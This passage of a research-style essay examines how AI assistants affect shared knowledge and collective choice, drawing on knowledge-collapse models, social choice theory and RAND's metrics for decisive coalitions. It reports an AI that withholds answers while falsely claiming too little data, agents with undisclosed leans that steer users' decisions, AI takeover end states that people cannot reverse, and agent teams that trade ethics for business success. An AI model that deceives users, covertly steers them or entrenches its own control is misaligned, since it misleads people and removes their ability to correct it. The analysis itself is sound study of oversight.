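The results so far on majorities, cascades and learning all assume that there is a fact to discover. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. There is a correct answer to whether clearing the forest would harm the water supply, but there may be none to whether a familiar landscape matters more than new homes. If 60 of 101 residents prefer the forest on those grounds, it makes no sense to say that the other 41 miscalculated.

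Most elections involve both kinds of question. Suppose 45 residents want to save the forest whatever happens to the water, 45 want to build whatever happens, and 11 would support building only if the water stays safe. Those 11 decide the vote. If each is independently right about the water 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time, so the town does better if they all follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time. But in a city of a million people with the same divisions, about 109,000 voters would decide based on whether the water stays safe. If they judged independently with the same accuracy, their majority would almost certainly be right, so following the assistant would make the result worse.

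A shared factual error can thus change who wins even if the assistant doesn't change anyone's values. Evidence that an ordinary chatbot makes people's choices more similar makes this more plausible, although those experiments didn't involve real elections.

Cascades apply less directly to election day, because people vote in secret and can't see how earlier voters chose. They could still form beforehand, through opinion polls, online comments and public endorsements. Unlike a single jury vote, elections also give voters a second chance. If the council clears the forest and the wells run low, voters can replace it, as long as they can learn the cause from a source other than the assistant that told them the water was safe.

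## How good personal advice can run down shared knowledge

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of AI feedback, everyone starts with some information of their own. People get much of that information by working on their own problems, and an assistant that handles those problems gives them less reason to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what this could do to the knowledge people share.

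Suppose Ana's well is running low and she has to decide whether to deepen it. She needs general knowledge about how groundwater behaves in the area and personal knowledge about her own well. If she investigates, she learns about both, and what she learns about groundwater reaches her neighbours. If an assistant tells her accurately about her own well, she decides better with less effort, but the town learns less about its groundwater. If everyone relies on an assistant this way for long enough, the town may have too little general knowledge for personal advice to remain useful, an outcome called knowledge collapse.

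### How the model works

In each period of the model, a new group of people makes decisions. Each person must estimate a general fact, which matters to everyone and changes over time, and a personal fact, which matters only to her. The model measures knowledge by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so higher precision means a more accurate estimate.

Let X be the precision of the general knowledge that everyone shares, and Y the precision of what one person knows about her own situation:

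Y = p + ke + τ.

Here p is what she knows without trying, e is her effort, k is how much she learns from each unit of effort, and τ is the precision of her assistant's advice.

In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are within 1 unit of the truth. The chance of this is G(X) × G(Y), where G is the probability that an error of the given precision is small enough. It is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4. She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains her:

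k × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(α − 1).

The term g(Y) is the rate at which G rises with personal precision, and it shrinks as Y grows. α, which is above 1, sets how steeply the burden of effort rises. An accurate assistant raises Y and so reduces the reward for effort. General knowledge increases that reward, because facts about her own well are worth more to someone who understands groundwater.

Shared knowledge then changes by the rule

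next X = 1 ÷ [d + 1 ÷ (X + Ke)].

K measures how well the community pools what its members learn, and d measures how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. One person's effort barely changes X, the community's general knowledge, and any benefit goes to later groups, so she ignores it. Her contribution is a positive externality.

The next table applies these equations to invented values: α = 1.2, p = 1, k = 4, K = 200 and d = 0.25. Without AI, X settles at 3.41 and 71% of decisions succeed. Then everyone gets an assistant with τ = 2. The last column shows how one person without an assistant would do with the same shared knowledge.

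| Period | Shared knowledge X | Success with an assistant | Success without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.41 | 86% | 71% |
| 2 | 1.86 | 76% | 62% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 68% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 62% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 57% | 45% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 54% | 42% |

The assistant cuts the reward for effort by about 70% in the first period, and people respond by cutting their effort by more than 99%. In every period, a test comparing one user's results with and without the assistant would show a clear benefit. But from the third period on, people with assistants succeed less often than people did before assistants existed.

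### When only collapse remains

How far shared knowledge falls depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it drops. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of effort, and in the model it equals 1/(α − 1).

If the elasticity is below 4, X settles at the same positive level from any positive starting point. More accurate advice lowers that level, but the community can't get trapped at zero.

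If the elasticity is above 4, halving the reward cuts effort to less than a sixteenth. As long as advice isn't too accurate, there are then two stable steady states, one with plenty of shared knowledge and one with none, and a tipping point between them. A community that starts below the tipping point learns too little to keep up with a changing world, so its shared knowledge gradually falls to zero. More accurate advice lowers the level of knowledge in the good steady state and raises the tipping point until the two meet. If advice is more accurate than that, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero wherever the community starts.

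The illustration has an elasticity of 5, and the threshold is at a τ of about 1.07.

| Precision of advice τ | Success in the first period | Success in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | 71% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 72% |
| 1 | 79% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 0% |

Welfare in the model is the chance of success minus the cost of effort. In the illustration, long-run welfare rises from 0.66 without assistants to 0.71 when τ is about 0.56, then falls as τ rises further. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on p, long-run welfare in the good steady state has a single peak, beyond which better advice makes people worse off. Welfare can even peak with no AI advice. This is also true when the elasticity is below 4, and welfare then approaches zero as advice approaches perfection.

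*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. In its model, AI systems get worse as they train on AI-written text, whereas in the knowledge-collapse model, the advice stays just as accurate but people lose the background they need to use it.

### What has happened on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

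The main evidence that Acemoglu and colleagues cite comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

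It has since fallen much further. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's own database.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2.18 million |
| 2022 | 1.34 million |
| 2023 | 0.79 million |
| 2024 | 0.40 million |
| 2025 | 0.11 million |

The decline began before ChatGPT, and newcomers had long complained of hostile moderation, so AI doesn't explain all of it. Fewer questions also needn't mean less new knowledge, because many questions repeat old ones. The early signs were encouraging. Research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, found that questions on familiar combinations of topics fell by about 10,700 a month after ChatGPT's release, while questions combining topics in new ways rose by about 1,700. By July 2026, however, the whole site was getting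 fewer than 1,700 questions a month.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorted questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists. But the number of advanced questions can still fall sharply if the total shrinks enough. If the same shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from roughly 17,000 a month in 2022 to 1,800 in December 2025.

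Programmers may still be sharing what they learn, but in places researchers can't see. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives private chats and company wikis as examples, and describes distinguishing such a move from a real loss as the main empirical problem. *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) gets somewhat closer to an answer by following about 38,000 freelance developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Developers used to comment on and review other people's work more in the quarters when they produced more themselves. That link weakened by about 44% after mid-2022, and among 237 surveyed developers, the timing of the change matched when each said they had started using AI. This fits the model, in which people get more done while contributing less to others, but this study also covers only public activity.

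The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker than the knowledge-collapse paper implies. That paper cites *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) as showing that people read and write less on Wikipedia about topics that ChatGPT covers well. Lyu and colleagues did find that views of such articles fell relative to others, but they call the evidence on edits inconclusive. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025 and found little evidence that AI had changed long-term trends in participation. Wikipedia's editors may tend to keep contributing even when readers get their answers elsewhere.

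### Would people really stop learning?

That difference matters because collapse requires highly elastic effort, and nobody has measured the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary by field. Doctors and engineers keep learning because of licences, liability and professional pride, while someone who only wants a program to run may stop as soon as an assistant can fix it. They suggest measuring the response by giving teams assistants at different times and comparing how much each team contributes to public knowledge. They admit that this would capture only visible, short-run contributions, while collapse depends on how people respond over many years.

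They also point to a long history of similar alarms, going back to Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. That history is a reason to be cautious about new predictions of decline. But writing stored and spread people's reasoning, while an assistant can do the reasoning for them, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge.

The model also assumes identical people who each live for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies have older experts who teach and correct others because they care about the next generation or their own reputation. Better personal advice doesn't remove those motives, so these experts keep adding some general knowledge, and the stock can't fall to zero. This is a good objection to complete collapse, but it is less reassuring over several generations, because today's experts learned by doing the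 kind of work that assistants now do for beginners.

The outcome also depends on how people respond when their decisions start to fail. In the model they learn even less, because effort brings less benefit when general knowledge is scarce. Real people might respond to failure by returning to the basics. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a related trap, in which people copy others or an AI instead of learning for themselves. People escaped the trap when they could relearn something after a failed copy. The knowledge-collapse model rules out this escape because a person's effort never improves the general knowledge she uses herself. In reality, someone who studies groundwater can use what she learns straight away.

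A final assumption in the model is that personal knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, which is why success falls to zero in the illustration. But a patient who takes the right dose can recover without knowing how the drug works. If advice is often useful in this way, people would still lose general knowledge, but the loss would do them less harm.

### Can AI supply the missing knowledge?

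In the basic model, the assistant provides information only about its user's situation, but real assistants can also explain general subjects such as groundwater. Kallel and El Louadi call the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge the model's most vulnerable one, and cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AI also clearly adds to general knowledge in mathematics, where it now proves theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades.

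Kallel and El Louadi don't mention that the original paper has an extension for exactly this case. It adds a constant flow s of knowledge from "synthetic data", which AI generates without human effort:

next X = 1 ÷ [d + 1 ÷ (X + Ke + s)].

If AI also contributes to shared knowledge, that knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. Acemoglu and colleagues stress the reduction, but avoiding zero may matter more. In the illustration, people contributed a flow of about 20 before they had assistants. If AI contributes just 1, the long-run success rate with τ = 2 is 72% instead of zero, slightly higher than before AI. Such a small flow has a large effect because the first pieces of general knowledge are the most useful.

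The extension also keeps s fixed as advice improves. If the same technical progress raises both s and the accuracy of advice, shared knowledge could grow. A second extension lets better AI improve the pooling of human knowledge, but general knowledge still vanishes as advice becomes ever more accurate, unless pooling improves very fast. With α = 1.2, the proof covers any case where each extra unit of precision multiplies pooling by less than about 12.

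The answer probably differs between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to create new knowledge most easily where a computer can check the result, as with games, algorithms and formal proofs. AI's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence about similar fields, but weaker evidence about a town's groundwater, where someone has to drill test wells and record the results. AI could help analyse those records or run sensors, but only if someone pays for the measurements.

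### Less precise advice

The paper's first remedy is to make AI advice less precise by adding random noise to it. If shared knowledge has fallen below the tipping point, regulators would suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently cap the advice's precision at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper for policymakers, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), calls this level the "sweet spot".

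In the illustration, that means cutting τ from 2 to 0.56, which would lower Ana's chance of success in the first period from 86% to 75%. If her assistant were the only one with a cap, she would bear this loss without noticeably helping the town. A cap therefore prevents assistants from serving each user as well as possible. Users might still choose one together, as drivers may support a speed limit that slows each of them down.

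Whether such a cap respects autonomy depends partly on whether people are told about it. In the model, people know how precise their advice is and allow for it, so an announced cap doesn't distort their beliefs. If the cap were secret, they would trust the advice too much and their beliefs would be distorted.

The same distinction applies to a proposal in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025). The paper models an AI company that withholds answers on new topics so that users ask a human forum, whose answers then improve the AI. In one example, refusing to answer anyone for the first four of ten rounds raised total user welfare by about 8% and the company's revenue by 5%. Withholding here includes deliberately giving worse answers and claiming to have too little data. An assistant could respect Ana's autonomy while openly sending her to a forum, but not while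 lying to her about what it knows.

A cap would be hard to apply well even if everyone accepted it. To set it, regulators would need to know the elasticity of effort. A patient who gets a worse diagnosis today also can't wait for society's knowledge to recover. Kallel and El Louadi add that companies have no incentive to make their own products worse, and that countries leading in AI have little interest in an international limit.

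### Better pooling of what people learn

The second remedy is to pool human knowledge better, through public forums, professional networks and open archives. The paper proves that better pooling always raises welfare in the good steady state. No user has to accept worse advice, and a country or profession can do it alone.

Better pooling has diminishing returns, however. In a large community, the accuracy threshold rises only with the logarithm of the community's size. In the illustration, multiplying K by 10 raises the threshold from 1.07 to about 1.7, so advice with a precision of 2 still leads to collapse. Multiplying K by 100 raises the threshold to about 2.4, which is enough to avoid it. Better pooling can therefore delay collapse for a long time, but not indefinitely if advice keeps improving.

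Kallel and El Louadi suggest that an assistant could turn a developer's one-off fix into documentation that others can use. Ana's assistant could similarly offer to write up what she found out about local groundwater and publish it if she agrees. This would help the town without making the advice she gets less accurate.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) proposes that AI companies send human forums the questions their models can't answer, and that the forums choose which to publish. In simulations with real forum questions, the company got 51–63% of the learning value it could have had if both sides had shared all their information, and the forum got 58–70% of the possible engagement. The simulations used rough measures, such as page views for engagement, and assumed that the forums still had people willing to answer. A forum that has lost most of its experts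 may not be able to make such a deal.

### From shared knowledge to self-government

The model contains no voters, public offices or laws, and none of these studies measured what people know about public affairs, so the link between shared knowledge and self-government is an inference.

People often learn what they need as citizens while solving their own problems. Ana has little reason to study groundwater just to vote on the forest, since one vote among a thousand rarely decides anything. But if she learns about it while saving her well, she can use that knowledge at a public meeting. Once her assistant looks after the well, the vote alone may not give her enough reason to learn about groundwater.

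Accurate personal advice also can't fully replace that knowledge. Even if an assistant told every resident how clearing the forest would affect their own well, the residents might still be unable to judge whether the office's plan was sensible for the town. They need some general understanding to follow the office's reasons, object to its mistakes, and notice when the assistants they all use are wrong.

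In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that markets reward private predictions about people much more than public checking of claims, and that this could weaken democratic government. He recommends public institutions, such as universities and civic bodies, that keep claims open to inspection and challenge. This proposal would also help people pool their knowledge. The piece is commentary and does not test the argument.

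However, a town can govern itself without every resident understanding groundwater. It may be enough for a hydrologist, a reporter and a few campaigners to understand it, if other residents can hear and question them. AI assistants have also made it far easier for residents to get a general explanation when a vote comes up. And self-governing communities can lose active members for reasons other than AI. Reeves and colleagues found that a shrinking core of Wikipedia editors was doing more and more of the work of setting and discussing the site's rules, a trend that AI seems to have changed little.

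The inference is most convincing for local questions that no expert or company has a reason to study. If residents stop investigating their own wells, there may be no record of the groundwater for an assistant to explain.

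## Who can still decide an outcome: social choice and decisive coalitions

Even if every resident understands the groundwater and has an assistant that reports her views exactly, the town still needs a rule for turning a thousand views into one decision. That rule determines who can settle the outcome. Social choice theory is the study of such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as models and theorems about how individual votes, preferences or judgments become collective ones.

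A person is decisive between two outcomes if society ranks them as she does, whatever anyone else wants. Most people would agree that everyone should be decisive about something, such as whether to sleep on their back or side. An assistant that respects autonomy protects this kind of control.

### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), proved that even a little of this control can conflict with what everybody wants. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries once banned as obscene. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer to make Prude read it.

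| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Now give each of them the final say over their own reading.

1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's decision, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
2. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's decision, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
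3. Lewd therefore ends up with the book, although both of them would rather Prude read it.

If society also respects preferences that everyone shares, "Prude reads it" has to rank above "Lewd reads it". The ranking is then circular, so no outcome is best. Sen proved that, in general, no rule for collective choice can accept every possible combination of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and make at least two people decisive over one pair of outcomes each.

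This example isolates the question of whether protecting each person also protects the group, because nobody in it is misinformed, overworked or mistaken. Perfect assistants would leave Prude and Lewd where they are, so treating each user better can't solve the problem. But the paradox also arises without assistants, so it gives no reason to think that they make matters worse.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard devised a version about neighbours painting their houses. Suppose Ana loves blue and hates red, while Ben loves green and hates yellow. They dislike each other so much that each would accept an ugly house if the other had to live in one too. Left to choose, Ana paints her house blue and Ben paints his green, though both would prefer hers to be red and his yellow. Each does best by picking their favourite colour whatever the other does, just as each did best by using an assistant to write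 to the town office. Economists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

### Contracts, permissions and other replies

Julian Blau proved that the paradox in these examples can't arise without "nosy" preferences, meaning that people care a great deal about each other's private business. Sen suggested that liberty may depend on people respecting each other's personal choices, but an assistant that respects autonomy can't produce that respect by quietly changing its users' values. Some preferences about other people's choices are also reasonable, and a town that ignored them all would have little left to decide. If Ben's new pump would lower the water in Ana's well, for example, she has good reason to care what he does on his own land.

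Another reply is that people can trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would be better off. Gibbard showed that a weaker version of Sen's liberty condition, which lets people give up a right in this way, is compatible with respecting unanimous preferences. Assistants might make such deals easier to find. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it, and checking that she does would intrude on the privacy her right was meant to protect. Some contracts also harm people who haven't signed them, as when the landowners by the forest sold their right to object.

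Sometimes changing the order of decisions is enough. If Prude has to choose first, she knows that Lewd will read the book if she doesn't. So she reads it herself, which they both prefer to Lewd reading it. This doesn't help Ana and Ben, because Ben will paint his house green whatever Ana has done.

Robert Nozick and several later writers argued that Sen had described rights in the wrong way. They treated a right as a permission to act, whereas Sen treated it as a connection between a person's preferences and society's ranking. Prude may leave the book closed and Lewd may open it, and society respects both rights by letting them do so. This definition is closer to what a developer can test, which is whether an assistant left a decision to its user. It also implies that no one's rights are violated when Lewd ends up with the book. Yet both still prefer another outcome they could have had, and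 economists have proved several versions of Sen's theorem for rights of this kind.

Other changes to the definition of freedom haven't removed the problem either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that republican freedom, meaning protection from domination by others, leads to a version of the same paradox. Mapping Ignorance describes a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can remain even if people understand the same events differently.

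A reply inspired by John Stuart Mill is more useful for self-government. In this reply, the unanimity condition applies to the choice of laws and rights, and to the choices people make within those laws and rights, but not to every outcome. Everyone might agree to let people choose their own books, knowing this will occasionally produce a result nobody likes. They still govern themselves if they can change the law when such results become too common. On this view, Sen's paradox matters most when people can no longer change the rules they live under.

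### What Arrow's theorem means for faithful assistants

Changing the rules usually takes a vote, and voting has its own problems. Suppose the five members of the town's planning board each rank three uses for the forest site.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Keep the forest | Build homes | Open a campsite |
| Two | Build homes | Open a campsite | Keep the forest |
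| One | Open a campsite | Keep the forest | Build homes |

The forest beats homes by 3 votes to 2, homes beat the campsite by 4 to 1, and the campsite beats the forest by 3 to 2. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also discovered these cycles.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

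- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

Arrow's theorem takes everyone's preferences as given, so it applies even if assistants report them perfectly. It applies equally to a town with paper ballots, so it does not imply that assistants make collective choices worse. Most social choice theorists now draw milder conclusions from the theorem than the political scientist William Riker, who thought it showed that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Majority rule works well when there are only two options. Cycles may also be fairly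 rare. If every ranking of three options were equally likely, a five-member board would have a cycle about 7% of the time.

Arrow's framework uses only how people rank the options, and Sen argued that good collective choices need more information. Assistants could help collect it, for instance by asking Ana to rate out of 10 how strongly she feels about each option. The town would still have to decide whether an 8 from Ana means the same as an 8 from Ben, and residents would have a reason to exaggerate.

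### Counting decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory to track whether people still determine collective outcomes. They focus on decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants who can settle a collective choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

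Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. On the planning board, any three members can win a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If some members always vote as one assistant recommends, we can treat the assistant and those members as a single participant with several votes. The last two columns show how often each side would win if everyone else were equally likely to vote either way.

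| Members who follow the assistant | Minimal coalitions | Size of the smallest | Coalitions that include the assistant | Assistant's side wins | An independent member's side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | – | 69% |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

With two followers, the assistant needs only one more vote, so it can win with any of the three independent members. These pairings are three of the four minimal winning coalitions, and the fourth is the three independent members voting together. With three followers, the assistant decides every vote. The other two members can still vote, but they win only when they agree with the assistant.

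The first follower doesn't change the number of coalitions, but the second removes six. Someone who tracked only how many members use the assistant would see a steady increase and could miss how abruptly power shifts. Moon and Boudreaux intend their metrics to detect this sort of acceleration.

They identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have decision-making roles. If the town cut its board to three people, there would be three minimal coalitions of two people each. Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. If the town kept all five members but added two AI systems with a vote each, a majority would be four of the seven votes. Only five of the 35 minimal coalitions would consist entirely of people. The number of coalitions would rise even though people had lost power, so we also need to check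 who belongs to them.

The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the alternatives that reach human decision makers. The board could then keep all ten of its all-human coalitions and still lose much of its power. Detecting that loss would require counting the coalitions that can get an option onto the ballot as well as those that can choose among the options on it.

### The end state of one coalition

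In the model, agency erodes until a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A planning board with three members who always follow the assistant has reached that state in its own votes.

But a group can have only one minimal coalition without having lost agency. If the board required unanimity, its only minimal coalition would be all five members, and each would have a veto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard called such groups oligarchies in his work on Arrow's theorem, but an oligarchy can include everyone. We therefore need to know the coalition's size and membership to tell a unanimity rule from control by one assistant.

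In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse an end state in which AI systems are in control. The systems would have to choose to give power back. People might have lost the skills to take over. Removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated.

How serious this is depends on how much power remains outside the coalition. If voters can replace the planning board, an assistant that controls three of its members doesn't control the town. The same assistant would be much harder to remove if the voters, the election office and the courts relied on it too. A coalition that is decisive for every choice would also decide whether to change the rules, so nobody outside it could restore the old system by legal means. They might still strike, refuse to cooperate or leave, but a count of votes doesn't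 include those options.

### When an assistant follows its user

An assistant that respects autonomy doesn't tell its user how to vote. If all five board members use the same assistant and it helps each act on her own judgment, the board still has ten minimal coalitions. The members may vote the same way every time without forming a bloc, as long as each would vote differently if she changed her mind.

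Observing who wins isn't enough to find out who has power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the opinion of whoever is next to him. Two of the three members then agree, so the committee always decides as he wishes. He fits Arrow's definition of a dictator, although he only follows others. A faithful assistant could likewise seem powerful because its recommendations always match its user's vote. To find out whether it has influence, someone has to change the recommendation and see whether the vote changes.

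Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran an experiment of this kind. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and then recommend whether to continue a policy. Four steps in the analysis required choosing between two defensible options. A coin toss determined which option the agent favoured at each step and in the final recommendation. The agent made the best honest case for its side, but the participants didn't know that the researchers had assigned it a side.

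Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller estimated effect of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier steps. Its leans on those steps alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If someone reserves only the last decision for herself, the earlier choices may therefore have largely settled it already.

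More than half of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This doesn't prove the agent overrode their judgment. Both options were defensible, so a participant with no strong view had little reason to resist a good argument. People might follow an assistant much less on questions they care about, such as whether to keep a forest. It is also debatable whether an agent with an undisclosed lean fully respects autonomy, even if everything it tells its user is true.

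The effect on a group depends on whether the assistants lean the same way. If each of the five board members independently follows a shared assistant's lean 86% of the time, the majority will side with it about 98% of the time. The five members' decision then depends on how a company happened to train its model. If a separate coin toss set the lean of each member's assistant, the leans would often cancel out and no single source would settle the vote. Shared advice can also make voters' mistakes coincide, but the company's influence is a problem even when neither option is a mistake.

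None of this would appear in the board's formal rules, because each member would still have one vote and there would still be ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics can detect this loss only if someone first measures how advice affects votes.

### Who decides what is on the ballot

Agenda control can shift power even if each member's own assistant favors no option. Suppose the board first votes between two of the three uses for the site, then between the winner and the third. The clerk who prepares the meeting asks an assistant to suggest which two uses to vote on first.

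| First vote | Option added in the second vote | Result if members vote for the option they prefer each time | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest or homes | Campsite | Campsite | Homes |
| Homes or campsite | Forest | Forest | Campsite |
| Campsite or forest | Homes | Homes | Forest |

If members vote for the option they prefer each time, the option added last always wins. The clerk's assistant can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing the order.

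The members' own assistants could help them look ahead. In the first row, members would realise that the forest would later lose to the campsite, while homes would beat the campsite. The first vote is then in effect a choice between the campsite and homes, which homes win by 4 to 1. Looking ahead changes the result for each order, but the order still decides which option wins, so better advice to every member doesn't remove the clerk's power.

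The order matters in this way only because the majority's preferences form a cycle, but leaving an option out can matter even without a cycle. If a majority preferred the forest to either alternative, the forest would win in any order, yet the board couldn't choose it if the list included only homes and a campsite. An assistant that hid the forest option from its own user would be taking over her choice, and a test of that assistant could catch it. But if the clerk's assistant removed the option before the list reached the board, each member's assistant could still accurately report her view of the remaining two.

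Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways, because people don't know about the options that AI has excluded. Human officials have always drawn up shortlists too, and somebody has to if a town receives 400 suggestions. An AI system might miss fewer good ideas than a tired clerk. The greater risk is that if many towns use the same system, an option it ranks too low disappears from all of them, and no town can show the others that the option works.

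Members can protect themselves by keeping the power to add options. The board could publish every suggestion it received, let any two members put one back on the list, and draw the order of votes by lot. Drawing lots would stop anyone from choosing the result by setting the order, though it wouldn't remove the cycle. Personal assistants would help because each member could ask hers to look for good options missing from the list.

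### Minimum levels of human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions wherever the stakes are high, as in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on how much legitimacy a decision needs and how easily people could reverse it.

On the board with five people and two AI systems, two people could win a vote with the support of both systems. If the town required every winning majority to include at least three people, any three people could block a proposal, even if the other two and both AI systems supported it. This requirement would limit the power of AI systems that have votes, and a similar rule could stop the town from automating the board's human seats.

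But a minimum number of people doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Three members would satisfy the rule even if they all followed the same assistant or chose from a list that AI had already narrowed. A public office with only seven minutes for each filing could put a person in charge of every decision without anyone giving the cases much thought. The board could require members to record their own views before they see any advice, much as Boudreaux says he sets out his own ideas before asking a model. This would at least show how often the advice changes their minds.

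RAND also suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority has become. Boudreaux worries that millions of individually reasonable choices to delegate could lead to a situation where "no human is really deciding anything". However, a low override rate is hard to interpret. A member who checks every recommendation and finds 98% of them sound will override 2%, but so might a member who hardly reads them. To tell the two apart, an auditor could insert a few recommendations with known flaws and see who catches them. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

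Strictly requiring a minimum number of approvals can also do harm. If a water system needs three signatures before it can shut off a contaminated supply, people may drink the water while officials look for the third signatory. The town could instead let the software close the valve at once and require people to decide whether it stays closed. This would work because the valve is easy to reopen. It wouldn't suit an action that is hard to reverse, such as clearing a forest.

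Counting people also doesn't reveal whom they answer to. If three executives of one company controlled every decision in the town, the only minimal coalition would be entirely human, but the residents wouldn't be governing themselves. A minimum for public decisions therefore has to specify who the people are, how they got their positions and who can remove them.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations also test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires them to keep enough expertise and institutional knowledge. The planning board could decide a few cases each year without assistants and compare the time taken and the quality of the reasons with those in its usual work. If the members could no longer reach decisions they could explain, the town would know that its right to stop using the assistant had become hard to exercise.

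## Whether the alignment of single agents carries over to groups

Researchers test whether an AI agent's good behaviour carries over to groups by measuring how it behaves alone, then putting copies of it in a group. They can repeat these experiments many times, whereas nobody can rerun a town's planning vote with and without assistants. These are the most direct tests so far, though few of the agents in them work for different people.

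### Teams that do better business and behave worse

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent built on the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1. It uses 12 tasks in which business success conflicts with ethical behaviour.

Ten tasks took place in a simulated consultancy. A client asked for a business plan, and agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other until one of them wrote the proposal. The researchers based each request on a US federal agency's action against a company. In the other two tasks, agents built software. One system was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost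 eight times as much as discharging one.

The researchers could directly count views, costs, false articles and missed sepsis cases for the software. A language model graded each of the consultancy's proposals on business value and, separately, on how well it followed principles from Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training. A low ethics score means the proposal departed from Anthropic's own published standard.

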